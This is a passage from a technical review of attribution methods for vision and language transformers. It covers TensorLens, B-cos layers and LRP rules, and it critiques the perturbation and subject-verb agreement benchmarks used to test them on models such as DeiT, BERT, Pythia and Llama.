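Most vision transformers have no matching text model, and many have more complicated blocks. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) addresses both problems. Its program follows the recorded computation backwards from the output, splitting every sum until it reaches a nonlinear step. The program works with readout from [CLS] or from averaged patches, and the paper applies it to DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT.

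They then trained a separate linear map for each component to translate its contribution into CLIP's space. The maps must be close to rotations so that a component's strongest features remain its strongest after translation. For DeiT, they could check the resulting descriptions against ones based on the model's own classifier. On average, only 18.5% of a component's top ten descriptions matched exactly, compared with 8% when all components shared a single map. Text labels for models other than CLIP are therefore only approximate.

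As with CLIP, the program returns only direct contributions, and a "token" is a position at the input of a component, not a patch of the original image. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) applies a similar decomposition to a convolutional version of CLIP, where attention occurs only in a final pooling layer. The positions in that layer are also mixtures, because the earlier convolutions have combined neighbouring pixels.

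### Building the linear map into the model

A different approach is to change the model so that its linear map is easier to interpret. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace linear layers with a transform that responds strongly only when the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. For an input x and a weight vector w of length 1, with c the cosine of the angle between them, its output is

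‖x‖ · |c|ᴮ · sign(c) = |c|ᴮ⁻¹ · (w · x)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear unit multiplied by |c|ᴮ⁻¹. Holding that factor fixed makes the transform linear, as TensorLens does with the activation ratio. With B = 2 and an input of length 1, the output is 1 if the input and weight vector point in the same direction, and 0.25 if they are 60 degrees apart, where a linear unit would give 0.5.

Training therefore has to align the weights with patterns in the images to produce large outputs. Böhle and colleagues report that the resulting maps highlight features relevant to the task and that accuracy on ImageNet stays similar. *B-Cos Aligned Transformers Learn Human-Interpretable Features* (2024) replaces all the linear transforms of the original ViT with B-cos transforms. It computes two B-cos transforms in place of each linear one and keeps the larger output, so a linear map has to freeze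 that choice as well.

These models and ordinary ViTs both have an exact linear map for each input, so neither is more exactly linear than the other. The benefit of these models is that training shapes the map itself. But explaining an existing ViT this way would require training a new model and explaining that one instead. Freezing the attention weights also still leaves out how patches determined where the model attended.

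### LRP rules for images and text

LRP matches the class score of T only if it divides relevance at linear layers in proportion to each input's term. Researchers call this the ε rule, after the tiny number it adds to the denominator. Arras and colleagues note that it works well for text, but that other rules suit vision models better, especially in convolutional layers.

The difficulty comes from terms that nearly cancel. Suppose two positive inputs add 10 and −9 to a neuron, so its output is 1, and its relevance is also 1. The common rules divide that relevance as follows:

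| Rule | Input that adds 10 | Input that adds −9 |
|---|---|---|
| ε, with ε close to zero | 10 | −9 |
| γ, with γ = 1 | 1.82 | −0.82 |
| α-β, with α = 2 and β = 1 | 2 | −1 |
| α-β, with α = 1 and β = 0 | 1 | 0 |

The γ rule adds γ times each positive weight to that weight before dividing the relevance, so here it counts the positive term twice. The α-β rule divides α times the relevance among the positive terms and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. Both rules keep the total at 1 but prevent the large scores of opposite sign.

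Negative scores are especially troublesome in images. Edge detectors subtract neighbouring pixels of similar brightness, and a deep convolutional network repeats this cancellation in many layers, which can produce a speckled heat map. In text, a word's score is the sum of scores for hundreds of embedding entries, so much of the cancellation happens within that sum. The remaining negative scores can be useful, for example in showing that a word counts against the predicted class.

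A ViT lies between BERT and a convolutional network. Its blocks have the same linear layers as BERT's, and a patch score, like a token score, is a sum of hundreds of entries, so the argument for special vision rules is weaker than for a convolutional network. That argument is strongest at the patch embedding, where scores for single pixels first appear.

Using the ε rule for all three model families ensures that the scores measure the same quantity, the class score of T. If an experiment uses γ for ViT and ε for BERT, a difference between the results could come from the rule. However, the ε rule may produce unreadable pixel maps. One compromise is to use T down to the patches and apply the γ rule only within each patch. The γ rule then cannot move relevance between patches, because each patch's embedding depends only on its own pixels, position vector and bias. The patch scores therefore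 remain comparable with word scores.

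## How the attributions score in tests on each family

If an attribution is faithful, removing the tokens it ranks highest should change the output more than removing other tokens. Atad and colleagues ran this perturbation test on all three families. They removed up to 30% of the input, starting with the highest-ranked tokens, and plotted the change in the output against the share removed. A method's score is the area under this curve, so higher is better.

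The main text describes the curve as the model's accuracy, which should fall. The figure captions describe it as the mean squared error between the final vector at the readout position before and after removal, and only this measure fits the reported numbers.

This measure counts changes in every direction, even ones that don't affect the model's answer. Suppose three tokens contribute (1, 3), (1, −3) and (2, 0) to a final vector of (4, 0), and the classifier uses only the first entry. The third token adds the most to the logit and has an input-output score of 8, compared with 4 for each of the others. But with everything else frozen, removing the third token would give a mean squared error of 2, while removing either of the others would give 5.

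The comparison included eight older methods, which pair four ways of scoring tokens within a layer with two ways of combining layers. The first way of scoring uses attention weights alone, and the second combines them with the value vectors. The other two extend this by adding the residual connection and either one or both normalisations. Atad and colleagues combined the layers either by multiplying them, as in rollout, or by averaging them. They did not include a random ranking, which would have shown how much of each method's test score comes from removing tokens, regardless of which ones.

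### Images and film reviews

TensorLens did clearly better than the older methods on image classifiers and on masked models reading film reviews:

| Model | Input-output score | Norm score | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base, photographs | above 0.82 | 0.66 | below 0.6 |
| BERT-Base, film reviews | above 0.158 | 0.101 | below 0.09 |
| ModernBERT, film reviews | 0.112 | 0.081 | 0.077 |

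The results for a smaller DeiT and for RoBERTa followed the same pattern. On DeiT and BERT, TensorLens scored best at every share of the input removed, so its lead doesn't depend on the 30% limit.

The input-output score beat the norm score in all three rows, as expected, because the norm score doesn't use the token's own vector. On ModernBERT, the norm score was hardly better than an average of older attention-based scores, so most of TensorLens's advantage there comes from applying the map to the token rather than from the map's size alone.

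### The lead disappears in next-word prediction

Atad and colleagues also tested three causal models, Pythia-1B, Pico-570M and Phi-1.5, on Wikipedia text. The readout position was the last token, and this time they included the class-specific score. These are the results for the final vector:

| Model | Norm | Input-output | Class | Best average over layers | Rollout versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
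| Pythia-1B | 3.708 | 3.603 | 3.683 | 3.708 | 0.213–0.306 |
| Pico-570M | 0.222 | 0.223 | 0.22 | 0.225 | 0.014–0.090 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.934 | 0.053–0.079 |

A plain average over layers matched TensorLens on Pythia and beat it on the other two models. Atad and colleagues write that their method always came first or second, but on the final vector of Phi-1.5 it came third, behind two of the averages.

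They also measured how much the probability of the originally predicted word changed. TensorLens scored 0.147, 0.129 and 0.143 on the three models, and the best average scored 0.148, 0.129 and 0.144. Differences this small are hard to interpret without error estimates.

The scores may be so close because several methods destroy the prediction almost at once and so get nearly the maximum score. If 30% of the input counts as 0.3 on the horizontal axis, an area of 0.147 means that the probability changed by 0.49 on average. A probability that starts at 0.5 can't fall by more than 0.5.

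Atad and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict the next word behave locally, which makes perturbation tests less informative. Rollout's poor results are consistent with this. Under a causal mask, rollout tends to rank the earliest tokens highest. The texts had 128 tokens, so removing the top-ranked 30% leaves most of the last 90 intact. Pythia's final vector then changed less than a tenth as much with rollout as with the averages.

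The best average for each model includes the residual connection, which carries the last token's own vector. Such an average probably ranks the last token near the top, and removing that token should make predictions much worse when the task is to continue the text. A good check would be to remove the latest tokens first, without using the model to rank them. If this scored as well as TensorLens on Pythia, the test would be measuring little more than recency.

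But causal models don't always rely mainly on nearby tokens. When Jin and colleagues had causal models look up items in artificial lists, a token's position had little to do with its effect on the answer. Such prompts might show a difference between TensorLens and the averages that ordinary Wikipedia text does not.

### A causal model that classifies reviews

One of Atad and colleagues' results helps test their explanation. They fine-tuned Gemma3-270M, a small causal model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The input-output score was 0.049 and the norm score was 0.029, while the best older method scored 0.024. So TensorLens can clearly outperform older methods on a model with a causal mask.

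Rollout also did much better here than on Pythia, relative to the averages. Its versions scored 0.014 to 0.019, and the averages scored 0.020 to 0.024. The words that reveal a reviewer's opinion can be anywhere in the review, so a method that removes the beginning first will still remove some of them early.

The language experiments fall into a table with one empty cell:

| | Film reviews | Next or missing word in Wikipedia text |
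|---|---|---|
| No causal mask | BERT, RoBERTa, ModernBERT: clear lead | not tested |
| Causal mask | Gemma3-270M: clear lead | Pythia, Pico, Phi-1.5: no lead |

The result for Gemma3 favours the task over the mask as the explanation, but it isn't conclusive because Gemma3 and Pythia also differ in their texts, fine-tuning, size and block design. Both use the last token as the readout position, but Pythia predicts what follows that token, while in Gemma3 it is only the position used to classify the whole review. BERT differs from Pythia in all these respects and in the mask.

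Testing BERT on hidden words in Wikipedia text would fill the empty cell. A better experiment would use the paired Ettin models of Weller and colleagues, which differ only in attention pattern and pretraining objective. One could test both models in a pair on word prediction, then fine-tune both on reviews and test them again.

### Why raw scores can't be compared across models

Pythia's best score is about 23 times as high as BERT's, but its attributions aren't necessarily 23 times as faithful, because the mean squared error depends on the scale of the final vectors. Doubling a model's final vectors and halving its output weights would leave its predictions unchanged but quadruple every score in the test.

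Dividing by the best competing method's score on the same model removes this problem. The ratio is at least 1.75 for BERT, about 2 for Gemma3 and 1 for Pythia. The ratio still doesn't measure faithfulness on a common scale, because models also differ in how they react to damaged input.

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, demonstrated this with BERT and RoBERTa, two masked models with very similar designs. They ranked tokens by integrated gradients and replaced them one by one with a marker for unknown words until the predicted class changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average share of tokens they had to replace. These are the results for a task of detecting toxic comments:

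| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Classification quality (F1) | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Fidelity | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Comments whose class never changed | 9% | 86% |

The two models classify comments equally well, but one has more than twice the fidelity of the other. This is partly because about 91% of the comments were inoffensive. Removing words from an inoffensive comment shouldn't make it toxic, so the model's prediction should stay the same, but the test gives its attributions a lower score when it does. On tweets about climate change, RoBERTa had the higher fidelity, 72.2 against 67.8.

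Crothers and colleagues conclude that such tests can compare different explanations of one model but not the interpretability of different models. If this holds for BERT and RoBERTa, it applies even more strongly to BERT and Pythia, or to a language model and a ViT.

### What it means to remove a token

A transformer has no setting for "this token is absent", so anyone testing an attribution must either replace the token with something else or delete it and run the model on a shorter input. Atad and colleagues do not state which they did.

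The choice affects what a test of T measures. Suppose we replace the vector xⱼ of token j with another vector m and keep everything else frozen. The output at position i then loses

Tᵢⱼ xⱼ − Tᵢⱼ m

This equals the token's contribution only if m is zero. Other kinds of removal take away something else:

| What happens to the token | What the frozen output loses |
|---|---|
| A zero vector replaces it | its contribution, Tᵢⱼ xⱼ |
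| [MASK] replaces it | Tᵢⱼ (xⱼ − m), where m is the vector of [MASK] at that position |
| Average-colour pixels replace an image patch | Tᵢⱼ E vⱼ, the part that comes from the pixels |
| The model runs without it | Tᵢⱼ xⱼ, and whatever other tokens passed on through its position |

A zero vector therefore matches the algebra best. But no real token has a zero vector, so the model's response to one may reveal little about how it handles ordinary text.

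#### Masked models

Pretraining made BERT familiar with [MASK], so removing tokens seems easiest in BERT, but perturbation tests often remove far more than the roughly 12% of tokens that [MASK] replaced in pretraining. For example, Eggen and colleagues kept only the top-ranked 20% of tokens in one of their tests on BERT classifiers and masked the rest.

Fine-tuning adds another problem, since a classifier trained on complete reviews may never have classified one with gaps. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) warns that masking is likely to give a model inputs unlike those it was trained on, which can make an otherwise sound method unfaithful. It proposes changing the model so that it supports masking. This makes the test more trustworthy, but the results then apply to the changed model, not the original classifier.

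An example from Crothers and colleagues shows how much the method of removal can matter. A classifier gave the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99% probability of being positive, and integrated gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Replacing all three with the unknown-word marker lowered the probability to 72%, whereas deleting them lowered it only to 88%. As Crothers and colleagues replaced more words, the probability rose again, reaching 95% when only "words" was left. The prediction stayed positive throughout, even though the attribution had found the right words.

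#### Causal models

Most causal models have never seen a blank during training. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how strange their altered inputs look to such a model. They called a sentence abnormal if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original sentences. They compared an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, used as it was, with a version that they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. For each, they altered 10 to 50% of the tokens, chosen by three attribution methods:

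| Method of removal | Abnormal, instruction-tuned model | Abnormal, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word marker | 97–100% | 1–2% |
| Mask marker | 93–99% | at most 0.5% |
| Blocking attention to the token | 63–81% | at most 0.1% |
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 1–11% | 0–2% |

For the fine-tuned model, the removal method also had little effect on which attribution methods ranked highest. For the instruction-tuned model, the rankings agreed only when another language model had rewritten the text.

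The low numbers for the fine-tuned model may be less reassuring than they look. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used each model's own probabilities to detect abnormal text, and they cite evidence that fine-tuning makes models worse at detecting such text. The numbers may be low because the fine-tuned model can no longer distinguish normal text from abnormal text. Its rankings hardly depended on the removal method, which is stronger evidence that the test works for this model.

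This may also explain the TensorLens results. Gemma3-270M had been fine-tuned for its task, whereas the next-word tests used general language models. Removal may have given a clear ranking on Gemma3 and an unclear one on Pythia because only Gemma3 can handle text with gaps.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose a test that leaves no gaps in the text. They mask the highest-ranked words and have a second language model fill them in so that the text supports the opposite label. The fewer words it has to replace before the prediction flips, the better the attribution. On short film reviews, flipping the fine-tuned model's prediction required replacing 33.5% of tokens when they were ranked by gradient size, and 44.6% when they were chosen at random. Integrated gradients did no better than chance, at 45.7%. On news articles, no method consistently beat random choice for the instruction-tuned model.

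Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that this test has a weakness too, because the second model may flip the label by exploiting a shortcut. The test also works only for tasks with a clear opposite or alternative answer. They tried it on classification but not on open-ended text generation.

#### Images

People who test image models often replace patches with a uniform colour. That colour can itself favour some classes, whatever the picture contained. *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (2023) avoids this problem by leaving patches out and running the model on the rest, which works because a ViT accepts any number of tokens. The paper tested the approach on ViT and DeiT.

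Deleting parts of the input disrupts text more than images. The remaining image patches can keep their position vectors, so the model still receives them as parts of the same grid. If one deletes a word in the usual way, the later words move up and may form a different sentence. Even for images, the remaining patches may gain influence because the attention weights that went to the missing patches shift to them.

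### Testing with the attention weights held fixed

Removing tokens can also change where the model attends, an effect that T excludes by design. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of test. With dynamic routing, the model computes new attention weights for the altered input. With fixed routing, it keeps the weights from the original run, so the output changes mainly because the removed tokens' content is missing.

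The same attribution can pass one test and fail the other. In the earlier example "red 3 blue 8 blue", T attributed the answer entirely to "8" and not at all to either "blue". This is right under fixed routing, because "8" supplied the content, but wrong under dynamic routing, because changing either "blue" makes the model attend elsewhere and weakens the answer.

The fixed test is also easier to pass for T. If one froze the normalisation factors and activation ratios along with the attention weights, replacing a token with zeros would change the logit by exactly its class score, and the test would only confirm the algebra. Fixed routing leaves the normalisation and activation functions free to respond, so the test checks only the part of the approximation that concerns them. Finding out what would happen if a word were missing requires dynamic routing.

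Huang and Chan also found a flaw in a popular "soft" version of the removal test, which keeps each token's vector with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise sets it to zero. Suppose two methods give three tokens the scores (0.8, 0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.2, 0). Both methods rank the tokens identically, but the first keeps 1.2 tokens on average and the second keeps 0.6, so the first can look better just because the model receives more text.

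To correct this, they raised each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same number of tokens on average. They tested the correction with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Their own gradient-based method did well when they removed important tokens, but no method was consistently best when they kept those tokens. TensorLens was not in the comparison. Testing it would require converting its signed scores to a scale from 0 to 1, and the choice of conversion could affect the result. The correction also doesn't make the inputs more natural, because the damaged text still contains vectors of zeros.

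#### A result for the class score

Despite these problems, setting vectors to zero remains common in tests of causal models, such as those in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of removal to test LRP with constant attention weights, a method that gives the same scores as the class-specific version of T.

They took 300 sentences and recorded the probability that GPT-2 small gave to a target word. They zeroed tokens from the highest-ranked down, then repeated the test from the lowest-ranked up. The score is the area between the two probability curves:

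| Method | Area between the curves | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup graph | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random ranking | −0.001 | 49% |

The class score of T therefore finds tokens that matter for next-word prediction, although it did worse than the other three methods. Two of these, AttnLRP and the lookup graph, give credit to the queries and keys that determine attention. The class score omits this steering, which may partly explain its worse result.

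Information Flow Routes, an older method that traces the sizes of vectors back through the model, complicates this explanation. Its scores are never negative and don't depend on which word is being explained, yet it nearly came first. A method can evidently do well in this test without distinguishing evidence for a word from evidence against it. One that does distinguish them may be more useful to a reader without scoring any higher.

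### A test with a known answer

In removal tests, researchers have to infer which tokens mattered. Arras and colleagues avoided this by choosing a task where grammar suggests which token should matter. A verb has to agree with its subject, so they checked whether an attribution for the verb's form, singular or plural, ranks the subject highly.

Their sentences come from Wikipedia, and each has at least one noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, like "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets". They identified the subject with an automatic parser and attributed the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms. After they removed unsuitable cases, about 28,500 sentences remained for each model family. They used only those for which the model chose the correct form.

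The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank. A sentence counts as 1 if a token of the subject has the highest score, 1/2 if the best-placed one comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. The average over all sentences was:

| Model | LRP (class score of T) | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient size | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.637 | 0.705 | not applicable | 0.718 | 0.149 |
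| BERT-large | 0.521 | 0.580 | not applicable | 0.551 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.808 | 0.551 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.852 | 0.546 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.623 | 0.366 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.557 | 0.311 | 0.326 |

The methods rank differently on GPT-2 and Llama. On GPT-2, LRP beats AttnLRP, and ALTI-Logit beats both. On Llama, AttnLRP is far ahead. Both models are causal, so the causal mask can't explain the difference. LRP and AttnLRP rank in the same order on the smaller and larger models within each family, so the reversal between families is unlikely to be an accident of one model.

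Arras and colleagues write that they do not yet understand the difference, because the models have mostly similar components. But Llama has gated feed-forward layers and rotary position codes, which GPT-2 lacks, and both matter for T. A rule for the gate can change which tokens get credit, and AttnLRP can credit tokens for their effect on attention, where rotary codes act. Either could contribute to the difference, but the experiment didn't vary them separately.

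Llama's start marker may also lower ALTI-Logit's test score. In the example heat maps, ALTI-Logit gives high attributions to both the marker and the subject. If the marker ranks first, the subject can score at most 1/2 for that sentence. Leaving the marker out of the ranking would be a simple way to measure its effect.

#### BERT had a different task

LRP scores higher on GPT-2 small than on BERT-base, but the scores are not directly comparable because BERT also received the words after the verb. The subject is easier to rank highly among 11 tokens, the average for the causal models, than among BERT's 30, so a random ranking scores 0.360 for GPT-2 and only 0.149 for BERT.

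A rough correction for this is to measure how much of the distance from a random score to a perfect one each method covers. LRP covers 57% on BERT-base, 54% on GPT-2 small and 31% on Llama 3.2 1B, so it does nearly as well on GPT-2 as on BERT, but worse on Llama. AttnLRP covers 65%, 43% and 72% on the same three models.

Arras and colleagues attribute BERT's longer inputs to its tokeniser. The main reason is probably that the inputs to Llama and GPT-2 leave out the second half of the sentence, since these two models have different tokenisers but the same average input length.

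The words after the verb also make the expected answer less certain for BERT. In "the key to the cabinets [MASK] a family heirloom", the singular "a family heirloom" supports "is". If BERT uses those words, a faithful attribution should give them credit, but the benchmark counts only the subject as correct. Ending BERT's input at [MASK] would make the comparison fairer.

#### How much a known subject can prove

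Even for causal models, the benchmark measures how well an attribution matches the grammar, and a model can get the verb right for other reasons. In "these keys to the cabinet", the word "these" also shows that the subject is plural. An attribution that gives "these" the most credit might describe the model accurately and still lose points.

The labels also affect the scores. An earlier benchmark by Javier Ferrando and co-workers took the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even if it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with these labels, and 0.81 after Arras and colleagues corrected them.

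Arras and colleagues also tried a measure based on signs. It counts the subject as right if its score is positive, and every other token as right if its score is zero or negative. Random signs get half the tokens right, while LRP got 34% on BERT-base, 45% on GPT-2 small and 24% on Llama 3.2 1B. They conclude that the measure is based on a wrong assumption. Many words can slightly favour the correct verb, so a positive class score in T doesn't show which word determines the verb's form grammatically.

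### Later comparisons across families

*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) compares attribution methods on text classifiers from more than one family. Its own method takes each token's vector, subtracts the corresponding vector from a reference text that the model assigns to a different class, and multiplies the result by the token's gradient and attention. The subtraction is meant to remove features that are irrelevant to the class.

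The main experiments on Contrast-CAT used BERT-Base on four collections of reviews and compared it with 11 other methods, including rollout and three versions of LRP. Contrast-CAT came first whether the most important or the least important tokens were removed first. It also came first in additional experiments on DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama 2.

This agrees with the Gemma3 result in that a method that does well on masked classifiers can also do well on causal ones. But these experiments all test classification, so they don't show what happens when the same models predict words. They also don't include TensorLens.

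The patch-dropping method was developed for vision transformers, but it was also among the three best on BERT in Han and colleagues' tests. It scores tokens by running the model on different samples of them, so it needs no rule for attention or feed-forward layers and works in much the same way on images and text.

Both methods have an advantage that T lacks, because they use removal to produce their scores. Contrast-CAT creates many candidate attributions, removes each one's top-ranked tokens and keeps only the candidates for which the class probability falls furthest. Han and colleagues then evaluate it by removing top-ranked tokens. SHAP, which was among the strongest methods in Eggen and colleagues' tests on BERT, has a similar advantage because it estimates a token's importance by masking many different subsets of the input.

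One can also search directly for the order of removal that gives the best test result. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* describes such a search, which masks one token at a time and keeps the most promising orders at each step. It needs many runs of the model, whereas T's class scores need one forward and one backward pass. The best order found indicates roughly how high any ranking could score on that model. Reporting T's score as a share of the gap between the scores of a random order and the best order found would make comparisons between BERT, Pythia and DeiT somewhat fairer, though the three models would still differ in how they respond to a missing token.
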